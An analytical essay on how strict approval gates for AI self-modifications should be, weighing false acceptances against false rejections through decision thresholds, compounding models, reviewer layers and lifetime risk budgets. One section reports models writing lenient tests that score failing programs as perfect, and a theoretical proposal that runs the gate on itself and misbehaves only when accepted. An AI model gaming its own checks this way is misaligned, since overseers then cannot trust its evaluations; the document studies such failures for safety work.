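# When Caution in Approving AI Self-Modifications Costs More Than It Saves

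## What an approval gate decides and how it can be wrong

A self-modification is a lasting change that an AI system proposes to its own prompts, tools, code, training procedure or weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model). For example, a language model that runs as an agent, carrying out tasks in many steps with software tools, can rewrite its own instructions or the code around it, and in principle it could retrain itself. Some of these changes help and some do damage. An approval gate is the rule, test or reviewer that decides whether to adopt a proposed change. It compares the proposal with the incumbent, which is the version in use.

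An approval gate can err by approving a bad change or by rejecting a good one. Making the gate stricter usually reduces the first kind of error but increases the second. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how often the system will face the same choice again.

### An agent that edits its own instructions

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) provides a small but complete example. Its agents consist of a fixed language model and a harness, which is the prompts, tools and code that make the model an agent. One agent, using the model MiniMax M2.5, attempted 64 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its original instructions told it to start by inspecting the workspace and looking for the smallest relevant thing to edit. In some failed runs, it explored at length and never wrote the required file. The researchers' software grouped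 the failures by cause and passed a summary to the same model, which proposed a new opening instruction to identify the required output file and create a first version of it as early as possible.

The gate then ran the old and new harness on two groups of tasks, with two attempts at each task. The failures had come from the held-in group; the model never saw anything from the held-out group. An edit passed if it raised the number of successes in at least one group and lowered it in neither. The new instruction and two other edits passed, and together they raised the success rate from 42.2% to 53.9%. On the held-out tasks alone, the rate rose from 40.5% to 61.9%. The 61.9% probably overstates the final version's performance, since the gate had used those tasks to choose the edits.

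This rule would reject an edit that gained ten held-in successes but lost one held-out success, despite the higher total. It would also accept an edit that gained a single success and lost none, although a model can succeed once by luck. *ScienceBuddy* (2026), a system for scientific work, has a simpler gate that accepts any rise in the average score and keeps the incumbent if there is a tie.

### From proof to test scores

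The idea of a gate for self-modification predates language models. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it finds a formal proof that the rewrite is useful. The proof must show that rewriting now yields more than leaving the code alone and continuing to search, so it accounts for better rewrites that might be found later. If the machine's axioms are true, it never adopts a change that fails this standard.

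The strictest gate in the literature "must ignore those self-improvements whose effectiveness it cannot prove", so it rejects some good changes by design. Part of this limit follows from the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The rest is practical, because a real machine runs out of time and memory before it finds most proofs.

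In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) considered such proofs impossible in practice and used benchmark scores instead. Their coding agent edited its own code over 80 rounds. Each new agent first tried 10 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to repair, and those that could still edit code tried 50 more. Only agents that solved over 40% of these and ranked among the top two were tested on further tasks, for a total of 200. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% over a run of about two weeks.

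The gate in this system was very loose. Any agent that compiled and could still edit code entered an archive, from which the program drew the parents of later agents. Even so, *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), an analysis of such runs, found that only 49% of attempted self-edits on SWE-bench produced a working agent. The ancestry of the best agent included two dips, at rounds 4 and 56, where the score fell below the parent's. A gate that required improvement at every step would have cut off that line, even though the dips may have been noise in the scores. Accepting poor agents also did little harm here, because nobody used the archived agents for real work.

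*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, traces this line of work to the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how promising all of an agent's descendants are. Newer systems that edit harnesses also rely on tests. They have reason to, because *Harness-R1* (2026) reports that when strong models are asked to edit a harness without rerunning it, their edits look reasonable but have unstable effects, and some lower performance.

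### Four outcomes

A proposed change either would help or would not, and the gate either accepts it or rejects it.

| | The change would help | The change would not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Gate accepts** | Improvement gained | False acceptance |
| **Gate rejects** | False rejection | Incumbent rightly kept |

A gate's power is the probability that it accepts a real improvement. A gate with 70% power rejects three in ten good changes on average.

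The table comes from the theory of statistical tests. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, observed that a test can rarely eliminate both errors, and that which error matters more depends on the case. They cited Laplace's problem of how many votes a court of judges should need to convict. The answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, and on "the danger to the community of released criminals".

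A gate that rejects every change makes no false acceptances. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much performance this sacrifices in a small experiment, using a numerical program that proposes changes to how finely it divides up 36 integration problems. With every change rejected, the program solved 47.2% of the problems. With a light test of eight comparisons per proposal, it adopted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs but still solved 75.8% of the problems. A long test reduced the observed false acceptances to zero and raised the final score to 77.7%. The light test's mistakes therefore lowered the score by about two points, compared with thirty for rejecting everything. However, this program could reverse a bad change with a later one, which won't be possible in every setting.

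*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) counts any accepted change that brings no improvement as a false acceptance, and separately counts the subset that do harm. In its tests with small language models on school mathematics, one gate kept any edit with a higher score. Of the edits it kept, 30% to 42% were false acceptances and 10% to 33% were harmful. The distinction matters when judging a stricter gate. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, a tighter gate gave up useful changes, and almost all of its reduction in error came from runs whose only mistakes were accepting changes with no effect.

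False rejections are harder to detect than false approvals, because a bad change in use can lead to complaints or falling scores, while a rejected good change goes unnoticed unless someone tests it later. *CoTrace* (2026), which alternates between training agents and editing their harnesses, reports 216 proposed sets of changes and ten accepted incumbents. A quarter of the proposals were copies with no changes, so rejecting them lost nothing. How many of the other rejected proposals would have helped is unknown, because they never went into use.

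### The threshold for a single decision

Suppose a change brings a gain G if it is good and a loss L if it is bad, and that keeping the incumbent brings zero. Let p be the probability, on the evidence at hand, that the change is good. Accepting is then worth, on average,

pG − (1 − p)L.

This is positive exactly when

p > L/(G + L).

With G = 1 and L = 4, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. With G = 1 and L = 99, it is 99%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so a 99% threshold makes sense if a bad change does about a hundred times as much damage as a good one does good.

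Doctors have used the same rule since 1975, when Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published it as a threshold for treatment. In *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Multiplying top and bottom by H gives H/(B + H), the formula above. Thresholds can differ widely. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat for malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy.

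A threshold can do harm by being too high or too low. Suppose a proposal is 95% likely to be good and G is 1. If L is 4, accepting the proposal gains 0.75 on average, and a gate set at 99% forgoes that gain. If L is 99, accepting it loses 4 on average, and a gate set at 80% accepts it anyway. In any one decision, a gate that is too strict forgoes at most G, while one that is too lenient can lose as much as L. Strictness therefore seems to do little harm when decisions are considered one at a time, and this changes only when forgone gains accumulate over many approvals.

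L depends on whether the false acceptance is recoverable, meaning that people can notice it and undo it with limited resources. If it is, L is the harm done before the error is undone plus the resources used to undo it. If nobody can set the process right, L includes the loss of all the progress the process would still have made. Most software edits look recoverable if the operator keeps the old version, although Wu and colleagues point out that restoring it does not bring back the resources already used.

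The formula also assumes that the only choices are to approve or reject the modification on current evidence. When further testing is possible, waiting is a third choice with its own value, which economists call option value.

### Three forms of caution and three prices

People who call for caution may mean quite different measures. One is to keep the same test but raise the threshold for passing it. This takes no extra time, but the gate then rejects more improvements, mostly small ones, because a large improvement would pass almost any threshold.

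In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a gate that makes the effect of caution easy to calculate. It runs both versions on the same tasks and counts a win where only the new version succeeds and a loss where only the old one does. It ignores the other tasks. If a loss weighs λ times as much as a win, wins must make up more than λ/(1 + λ) of the wins and losses combined. This is the threshold formula with G = 1, applied to a share of tasks instead of the probability that an edit is good. The gate also requires statistical confidence that the true share is above that level. At the 5% significance level, a candidate with no losses needs 5 wins when λ = 1, 14 when λ = 4, and 299 when λ = 99. Few agent benchmarks could supply 299 tasks on which the two versions differ. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their test, which ignores the size of wins and losses, can miss a small but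 consistent improvement.

Another option is a longer test, which can reduce both errors at once because it adds evidence, but it takes more work and delays the decision. In the integration experiment, the long test took about 8.9 times as many comparisons as the light one. When the researchers required more exact solutions, the light test made no false acceptances, and the long one reached the same final score with about three times the work. Under a standard bound that Wu and colleagues give, confirming an improvement half as large takes about four times as many observations.

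A narrower rollout keeps the same test but limits how many users receive the change at first. Suppose L = 99 if everyone receives a bad change at once, and a trial with 5% of users would reliably expose it. The loss from a bad change falls to 4.95, and the threshold for starting the trial falls from 99% to about 83%. The other 95% of users have to wait longer for the change. The calculation fails if the damage does not shrink with the number of users, as when one compromised machine is enough to leak a secret.

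Developers can combine these measures. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called MOSS that tests changes against failures that occurred in use, asks the user for approval, and returns to the old version if the new one fails its health checks. Good rollback lowers L, so an operator who has it can justify a lower threshold.

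### Whose gains and losses

G and L depend on whose gains and losses are counted. In an invented example, the developer gains 1 if a change is good and loses 4 if it is bad, so the developer's threshold is 80%. Users gain a further 9 from a good version and lose a further 6 from a bad one. Counting both groups gives G = 10 and L = 10, which lowers the threshold to 50%, so the developer's own threshold is too strict. Suppose people who never use the product would also lose 980 if the change made, say, a cyberattack easier. Counting them raises the threshold to 99%, and the developer's 80% is then far too lax. Counting more people therefore does not always call for a stricter gate.

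Published gates mostly settle whose interests count by leaving some people out. Cai and colleagues call an adoption reliable if it raises the expected reward across all of a system's user tasks, which is broader than counting only the failures that prompted the edit. But the average can rise while some users end up worse off, and harm to people who don't use the system counts only if the reward measures it. In medicine, Djulbegovic and colleagues include the patient's weighting of harm against benefit in the formula, so two patients with the same test results can rightly choose differently. A MOSS user can make a similar choice for a private agent, but nobody can consent in this way for everyone else affected by a widely used model.

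Several kinds of evidence bear on how strict an approval gate should be. Mathematics can show the effect of given error rates over hundreds of approvals, but the rates themselves must come from elsewhere. Economic models of waiting and game-theoretic models of rivals show which assumptions reverse the conclusion about how strict to be. Experiments can count false rejections because researchers can test the changes a gate rejected, but most use benchmark tasks where mistakes hurt nobody. Records from software, medicine and automated driving include real injuries and delays, but people wrote most of the changes under review in those fields.

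## How errors and missed gains add up over many approvals

When an approval gate rejects a good change, the system loses that improvement and whatever later improvements would have added to it. Bad changes that the gate accepts compound in the same way. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how many of the proposed changes are good.

### A model of repeated approval

The following model uses made-up numbers for illustration. A system starts with a value of 1 and faces a series of proposed self-modifications, of which a share q are good and the rest are bad. The gate accepts good proposals with probability b (its power) and bad ones with probability a. Each accepted good proposal multiplies the value by 1 + g, each accepted bad one multiplies it by 1 − l, and rejected proposals leave it unchanged.

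Since the changes multiply, it is easiest to work with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. On average, one proposal raises the log of the value by

q·b·ln(1 + g) + (1 − q)·a·ln(1 − l).

Multiplying this by the number of proposals and taking the exponential gives the typical final value, which about half of all runs exceed.

Suppose g and l are both 2%. A loose gate accepts 90% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones, while a strict gate accepts 50% and 5%. These are the typical values after 100 proposals:

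| Share of proposals that are good | Loose gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 30% | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| 39% | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 60% | 2.29 | 1.74 |

When 60% of proposals are good, the loose gate adopts 54 good changes and 12 bad ones on average, while the strict gate adopts 30 good ones and 2 bad ones. The strict gate therefore prevents ten losses, which together would have cut the value by 18%, but it misses 24 gains, which together would have raised the value by 61%. When only 30% are good, the strict gate misses 12 gains and prevents 17 or 18 losses, so it leads to a higher value than the loose gate.

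The two gates tie when

q/(1 − q) = [(0.30 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.50)] × [−ln(0.98)/ln(1.02)],

which gives q ≈ 0.39. The first bracket divides the bad acceptances that strictness prevents by the good ones it gives up. If the strict gate had a power of 80% instead of 50%, perhaps because of a longer test, it would win until about 72% of proposals were good.

Real checkers differ in similar ways. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, compared automatic checkers on an airline customer-service benchmark. A language model acting as judge passed 10% of failed attempts and 79% of successful ones. A program that looked for the expected actions passed 21% and 88%. The two had almost the same overall agreement with the benchmark's own scoring. With those rates in the growth model, the judge produces more growth until a little over half of proposals are good, and the program produces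 more when the share is higher. This is only a rough guide, because the rates describe attempts at 20 tasks rather than proposed changes, and the difference between the checkers was not statistically significant.

The share of good proposals can be very low. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent run 700 experiments on training a small language model, and that it found 20 improvements, or about 3%. Together they made the training of a larger model 11% faster, or roughly half a percent each. At 3%, both gates in the table produce a net loss, so an operator would do better to reject everything. The strict gate starts to produce a net gain when about 9% of proposals are good, and the loose one at about 25%. However, many of Karpathy's other 680 experiments may have had no effect, and accepting a change with no effect does much less damage than the 2% loss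 assumed here.

### The chance of at least one false acceptance

A common way to argue for strictness is to calculate the chance that a gate will ever make a mistake. If it faces n bad proposals and judges each independently, the probability of at least one false acceptance is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

With a = 0.05, the strict gate's probability of accepting at least one bad proposal is 40% after 10 bad proposals, 87% after 40 and over 99% after 100. For the loose gate, it exceeds 97% after only 10. ZayxShawn's gate has the same problem because it limits the probability of false acceptance to 5% for each candidate, not for the whole run. Keeping the probability to 5% over 40 bad proposals would require a gate that accepts only about 0.13% of them. A risk budget imposes this kind of limit on the whole run.

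This probability is misleading when errors are recoverable, because the formula leaves out the size of the mistakes and the gate's power. In the run of 100 proposals with 60% good, both gates will probably make at least one mistake, but the loose gate still ends up with 31% more value. The total damage is more informative. False acceptances reduce the final value by about 22% under the loose gate and 4% under the strict one.

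Rollback reduces this damage further. If the operator notices half of all accepted bad changes and undoes them before they do harm, the effective a halves for both gates, and the crossover falls from 39% to about 24%.

### Log growth and its limits

The log-growth criterion comes from gambling. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives unreliable tips on even-money bets and can reinvest the winnings. If the tips are right 60% of the time, betting everything on each one gives the highest average wealth. After ten bets the average is 6.2 times the starting sum, but the gambler has a 99.4% chance of being broke. Betting 20% of current wealth each time gives the highest expected log of wealth, and wealth typically grows by 2% per bet. Kelly used the log because it adds up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to it, and his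 argument did not depend on the gambler's attitude to risk.

For changes of 2%, the average and typical outcomes are almost the same. At q = 0.6, the average final values are 2.31 and 1.75, and the typical values are 2.29 and 1.74. For large changes, the average and typical outcomes can differ widely. Suppose a redesign is equally likely to double a system's value or cut it by 60%. Over a long series of such redesigns, the average rises by 20% per step while the typical value falls by about 11% per step, because a few very lucky runs account for the average.

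Log growth is the wrong criterion when gains do not build on each other. Kelly gave the example of a gambler who may bet one dollar a week but may not reinvest his winnings, and who should therefore maximise his expected winnings. An agent that adds separate tools for separate jobs, each saving a fixed number of hours, is in a similar position. With equal gains and losses, the crossover between the two gates is 38.5% when maximising expected gain and 38.9% when maximising log growth, so the choice of criterion hardly matters for small changes.

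Maximising log growth is also a poor guide for people who care more about avoiding losses than it assumes. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, showed this for an investor dividing money between a safe and a risky asset. Maximising log growth matches the investor's preferences only if a standard measure of risk aversion equals 1. If it equals 2, the investor should put half as much into the risky asset as log growth recommends. By the same reasoning, more risk-averse people could rightly choose a stricter gate than the one that maximises growth.

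The economist Paul Samuelson objected that even a very long series of good bets does not guarantee a good result. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) defended Kelly's method but agreed with this point. In a thousand simulated runs of 700 favourable bets sized by Kelly's method, 166 ended with more than a hundred times the starting wealth, and the worst lost 98% of it. Betting half as much cut the worst loss to about 86%, but only one run grew a hundredfold.

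Total loss creates a further problem, since the log of zero is minus infinity. The criterion ranks any gate with even a tiny chance of destroying the system below one that rejects everything, and it gives a one-in-a-million chance the same score as a one-in-two chance. To compare gates that might approve an unrecoverable change, someone has to assign a finite value to the loss.

### Recoverable and unrecoverable errors

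Whether an operator can undo an error depends partly on what it has saved. Wang and Qi tested this by changing the prompt of their airline agent and trying to reverse the change. When they restored a saved copy of the old prompt, the agent matched its original results as closely as two runs of the unchanged agent matched each other. They then hid the old prompt and asked a model to write a correction. With the model's three attempts, the agent's rate of matching its original results was 16 percentage points lower than an unchanged agent's would be. The gate rejected all three, but a system with no saved copy would have had no better option.

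Restoring the software does not undo what it did while in use. If it had issued a refund by mistake, restoring the old prompt would not recover the money. In the same experiments, live changes altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation. Twenty task outcomes went from success to failure and 18 from failure to success, so the average score barely moved, and an operator who looked only at the average would have missed most of the effect.

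Wang and Qi let a change go live without human approval only if the platform keeps the old version and has measured how reliable its checker is. If the old version isn't kept, they require human approval even when the checker is very good, because the same checker would have to approve the repair.

The compounding model can include unrecoverable errors. Suppose one bad proposal in 1,000 would destroy the system and cause a loss D to the outside world. At q = 0.6, over 100 proposals, the chance of accepting such a change is about 1.2% with the loose gate and 0.2% with the strict one. If destroyed systems count as zero, the average final value is 2.28 with the loose gate and 1.74 with the strict one. The loose gate therefore adds 0.54 to the average final value but raises the chance of the loss D by about one percentage point. It remains the better choice on average until D reaches about 54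 times the system's starting value.

That limit falls from 54 to about 3.6 if one bad proposal in 100 is unrecoverable. For a new kind of change, few people could say with confidence whether this frequency or the earlier one is closer to the truth. An outside loss of 54 times the model's value is easy to imagine if the model could help someone build a weapon, but may be hard to imagine if one company uses it to sort invoices.

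After 1,000 proposals, the loose gate has an 11% chance of disaster, against 2% for the strict one, yet the limit on D rises to about 38,000 times the starting value. The limit rises this much only because, in the model, the system's average value grows almost 4,000-fold while D stays fixed. A more capable system could probably also do more damage, so it would be unwise to argue for loose gates over long periods from this result.

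The model also assumes that nobody can tell which proposals are unrecoverable. If reviewers can, they can apply the strict gate to those proposals and the loose gate to the rest. The system then keeps nearly all of the loose gate's growth with the strict gate's 0.2% chance of disaster.

### Layers of approval

Organisations often try to reduce mistakes by adding reviewers. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how arranging fallible decision-makers in different ways affects which projects go ahead. A project needs every reviewer's approval in a hierarchy, but only one approval in what the paper calls a polyarchy.

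If two reviewers each approve 90% of good changes and 20% of bad ones, and make their mistakes independently, requiring both approvals lets through 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of good changes and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of bad ones. Requiring only one approval lets through 99% of good changes and 36% of bad ones. In the compounding model, requiring both produces more growth when fewer than about 64% of proposals are good, and requiring only one produces more growth above that.

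Adding more reviewers soon stops helping. Five reviewers in a row would let through 0.03% of bad changes but only 59% of good ones. Two reviewers already stop 96% of bad changes, so the other three mostly reject improvements. Five reviewers give less growth than two whenever more than about 16% of proposals are good.

*Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, a later paper by Sah and Stiglitz (1988), also covers committees that require more than one approval but not unanimity, and it includes the cost of evaluation. An extra reviewer is worthwhile only if the bad decisions they prevent outweigh both the improvements they reject and the work of reviewing.

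These calculations assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, but AI reviewers do not. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models that checked facts, mathematics, code and the truthfulness of answers. They estimated that the correlation between the underlying judgments that produce the votes averaged about 0.6 for openly available models from different families. For repeated samples from one model, the median correlation was 1.00, and a majority vote among three samples hardly reduced the loss from errors.

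With a correlation of 0.6, the two reviewers in the example would together pass about 84% of good changes and 10% of bad ones. The second reviewer still helps, but the pair lets through more than twice as many bad changes as it would if the reviewers were independent. With a correlation of 1, the second reviewer adds nothing.

Li and Hai also tested how many approvals a committee should require. Requiring a simple majority gave an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the number of approvals according to the relative severity of false acceptances and false rejections reduced the loss to 52.50, and also allowing for correlated mistakes reduced it to 50.77. The best number of approvals rose as false acceptances became more severe. In these tests, most of the improvement came from adjusting the number of approvals to the stakes, which a fixed rule of unanimous approval cannot do.

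### Dependent steps and fewer good proposals

The compounding model assumes that proposals are independent and equally likely to be good. In practice, one change can affect the next, and changes that pass individually may cause harm together. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) adds that a live change can alter the conditions in which a gate judges it.

Gains can still accumulate when later proposals depend on earlier ones. Cai and colleagues propose a rule that calculates a minimum gain across all user tasks before each adoption. They proved that even then, the total improvement is, with high probability, at least the sum of these minimums. But the operator has to collect new reference data after each adoption, and the chance of error adds up over the run. If users start to bring different tasks, the guaranteed gain shrinks.

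The assumption of a fixed q is harder to defend, because the easiest improvements may come first. Cai and colleagues constructed a case in which a successful first change leaves the system unable to generate any more good proposals. In a milder hypothetical case, 60% of the first 50 proposals are good and 20% of the next 50 are. The loose gate then reaches a typical value of 1.42 and the strict gate reaches 1.40. Starting with the loose gate and switching to the strict one halfway gives 1.60, so the best gate can change during a project.

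Gains also cannot compound indefinitely, because Cai and colleagues score performance between 0 and 1. Their first rule also assumes the largest loss it allows on tasks the system already does well. If the system fails 5% of its tasks and the rule allows an average change of 0.05 on the rest, the rule cannot confirm further improvement above a score of 0.9525, even before accounting for measurement error. Real improvements may still exist above that score. To accept some of them, Cai and colleagues propose measuring each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the maximum.

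### When changes can affect the gate

The values of a and b may change if the system can influence its own tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write programs that play Atari games and the tests for judging those programs. After ten rounds of editing, GPT-5.5 gave its Pong program a perfect score, but the program lost every point in the actual game. It also gave its Breakout program a perfect score, but that program averaged 7.4 points, compared with about 30 for a human player.

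Stricter self-written tests did not solve this. When GPT-5.5 could only strengthen its tests, it scored 7.2 on Breakout. With a separate, hidden test that the model could not edit, the score rose to 15.2, although results varied widely over the three runs. The hidden test worked better because it was independent, even though it was fairly lenient and rejected only programs that performed clearly worse than the incumbent.

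Guo and colleagues also derived a limit that can be used directly in the compounding model. The difference between b and a cannot exceed the largest difference between good and bad changes in the probability of any result the gate can observe. If a system's own tests give nearly the same results for good and bad changes, b and a must be nearly equal. Tightening the gate then lowers both rates and does little to separate good changes from bad.

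In theory, a proposal can defeat any fixed gate. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. The paper proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else, even if it uses randomness. Limiting the gate to a finite set of tests restores the guarantee only for the test score, and the paper constructs a chain of changes in which this score rises at every step while true performance falls. These worst cases do not show how often ordinary proposals behave this way, but they do mean that error rates measured on one source of proposals may not hold for another that can anticipate the gate's decisions.

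If a change affects the tests themselves, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests running the old and new tests on the same unchanged set of candidates and comparing both with a protected reference. The comparison shows whether the new tests lead to better decisions or only different ones.

A gate can also fail without tampering. Wang and Qi's platform used a language model to check whether training data came too heavily from a few tasks. In one set-up, it gave a score of 0.25 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data were, and reported no error. Two larger models given the same data did respond to the imbalance. Because the fault depended on the model and the set-up, Wang and Qi recommend remeasuring a checker's reliability whenever its model, prompt or settings change.

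## What a lifetime limit on errors does to improvement

A risk budget caps the total probability of false acceptance over a whole run, which a gate with a fixed error rate cannot do. Each decision uses up part of the total, so later proposals must meet a stricter standard, and good changes may eventually stop passing. Whether this happens depends mostly on how much evidence the gate can collect for each decision.

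### How a risk budget works

In the Statistical Gödel Machine, Wu and colleagues give the k-th proposal they test a level of d/[k(k+1)], where d is the total error budget. The level is the highest allowed probability that the gate accepts a proposal that brings no improvement. If d is 5%, the level is 2.5% for the first proposal, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. Because 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), neighbouring terms cancel, and the levels of an endless run add up to exactly d.

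The chance that the gate ever adopts a non-improving change is then at most d, because the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). The attempts do not have to be independent, which matters because each accepted change affects what the system proposes next. But each test must be valid given everything that happened before it, so the operator has to fix the candidate, the scoring rule and the level before collecting evidence. Failed and interrupted attempts also use up budget, and restarting the software must not reset k.

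If the measure of performance never changes, there is a probability of at least 1 − d that no adopted version is worse than the one before it. This holds only if the system cannot edit the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much of the error limit has been used.

Each test can be run as a betting game. The gate starts with an imaginary sum of 1 and bets a fixed fraction of its money on the new version winning each comparison with the incumbent. It accepts the proposal if its money reaches 1/level. If the new version is no better, the bets are fair at best, so the probability of ever reaching that sum is no higher than the level. At a level of 5%, the money has to reach 20, while for the tenth proposal under Wu and colleagues' schedule it has to reach 2,200.

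### How much evidence later decisions need

Wu and colleagues also give a formula for a simpler test with a fixed number of comparisons. To detect an average gain of m per comparison, it is enough to have

n > (2/m²) × (√ln(1/a) + √ln(1/β))²,

where a is the level and β is the acceptable chance of missing the improvement. Scores run from 0 to 1, so each comparison gives a difference between −1 and 1. For a gain of 0.10 and 80% power, the formula gives these numbers:

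| Test | Level | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Single test, no budget | 1 in 20 | 1,800 |
| 10th attempt | 1 in 2,200 | 3,270 |
| 1,000th attempt | 1 in 20 million | 5,770 |
| Millionth attempt | 1 in 20 trillion | 9,260 |

The significance level falls by a factor of a trillion, but the evidence needed rises only about fivefold, because it depends on the logarithm of 1/level. An operator who can keep adding comparisons at this slow rate could hold the power at 80% indefinitely and still keep the lifetime risk below 5%.

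Shrinking gains are a bigger problem than shrinking significance levels. Halving the gain quadruples the number of comparisons needed to confirm it, which is nearly as large an increase as going from the first attempt to the millionth. If a mature system had only small improvements left to find, they would be hard to confirm even without a lifetime limit on errors.

Wu and colleagues prove that an operator can reuse a fixed pool of tasks for the comparisons if, for every attempt, it fixes the candidate first and then draws tasks from the pool at random again. The result then holds only for that pool, so even thousands of valid comparisons could provide no information about whether the change helps on other tasks.

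### What happens when evidence is capped

Suppose instead that the gate can run at most 512 comparisons per proposal. Wu and colleagues calculated the power to detect a true gain of 0.10, which in their model means the new version wins 55% of comparisons. They did this for a betting test that stakes 20% of its money each time and checks the total after 32, 128 and 512 comparisons. They also calculated the highest power any test could reach with the same evidence.

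| Attempt | Level | Power of betting test | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | 5% | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| 1st | 2.5% | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10th | 0.045% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40th | 0.003% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The betting test itself is part of the problem. With a 55% chance of winning, Kelly's rule recommends betting 10%, and betting twice that much leaves almost no growth. A better test would help, but it could not restore the power lost to the budget. Even with bets of 10%, the money would typically grow only about 13-fold over 512 comparisons, well below the 2,200-fold growth required at the tenth attempt.

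Over a whole run, the declining schedule can reject many good proposals. Suppose each of 40 proposals has a true gain of 0.10 and the gate uses the best possible test. The gate would accept about 29 of them at a constant level of 5%, but only about five on the declining schedule. If the operator knew in advance that there would be 40 attempts and split the budget evenly, the gate would accept about nine. Even if the run went on forever and every proposal was equally good, the declining schedule would accept only about 13.

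Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose there is a constant C such that no test result is more than C times as likely for the actual proposal as for one with no effect. The power at each attempt is then at most C times the level, so the expected number of acceptances over an endless run is at most C × d, and the gate will almost surely stop accepting changes at some point. The theorem does not usefully predict when, since C can be as large as 2⁵¹² with 512 win-or-lose comparisons. It also does not apply if the amount of evidence per proposal keeps growing.

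### The argument that safe gates must stall

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion about safety. Let aₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and bₙ the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires two things of a gate:

- a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … is finite
- b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + … is infinite

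The first condition leaves a positive probability that the gate never accepts an unsafe change. The second condition rules out gates that eventually reject everything. Scrivens requires an infinite total because a self-improving system has no natural stopping point, so any finite target would be arbitrary.

The proof starts from the fact that a gate sees only some measurements of each proposal, and safe and unsafe changes can produce the same measurements. Whatever rule the gate uses, it accepts the proposals whose measurements fall in some region. If the gate shrinks this region to exclude unsafe changes, it also excludes safe ones. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about integrals, limits how favourable this trade can be:

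b ≤ C × aʰ,

where h is less than 1, and C and h depend only on how much the two groups overlap. For example, if the measurements of each group follow a bell curve and the curves are one standard deviation apart, C can be 2.72 and h can be 2/3. A gate that accepts one unsafe change in a million can then accept at most 0.027% of safe ones.

Now suppose the gate becomes stricter over time so that aₙ = 1/n². The total risk is finite, as the first condition requires. But bₙ is at most 2.72/n^(4/3), and these bounds add up to less than ten, so the gate would accept fewer than ten safe changes on average, however long it ran. The same argument works whenever aₙ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, provided the overlap is large enough for the inequality to hold with an h above 1/p, which is always true for bell curves.

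Scrivens acknowledges a gap in the impossibility result. Some schedules decline just fast enough to have a finite total but too slowly for the proof to apply. One is aₙ = 1/(n × (ln n)²), starting at n = 2. When the distributions are bell curves, this schedule satisfies both conditions, so safe acceptances continue without end, although they become very rare.

The gate in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* uses a slow schedule of this kind. With a 5% budget, it would allow the thousandth attempt about six times the level that Wu and colleagues' schedule does, and the millionth about 1,500 times, but it would allow less for the second through roughly the fiftieth. According to the paper, the gate still "favors safety over progress" and may reject changes indefinitely.

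A slow schedule does not help if evidence is bounded in the way Wu and colleagues describe. In that case b is at most C × a, so every schedule with a finite total risk also has a finite total of acceptances. Evidence that follows a bell curve avoids this because it is occasionally extremely strong. A gate limited to 512 win-or-lose comparisons can never receive evidence that strong.

### A ceiling for finite runs

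Scrivens also calculates how many safe changes a gate can accept in a run of N steps with total risk B. The best policy is to divide the risk evenly, because each extra unit of risk at a given step buys less power than the one before. The maximum is

N × TPR(B/N),

where TPR (the true positive rate) is the highest possible power at that level of risk.

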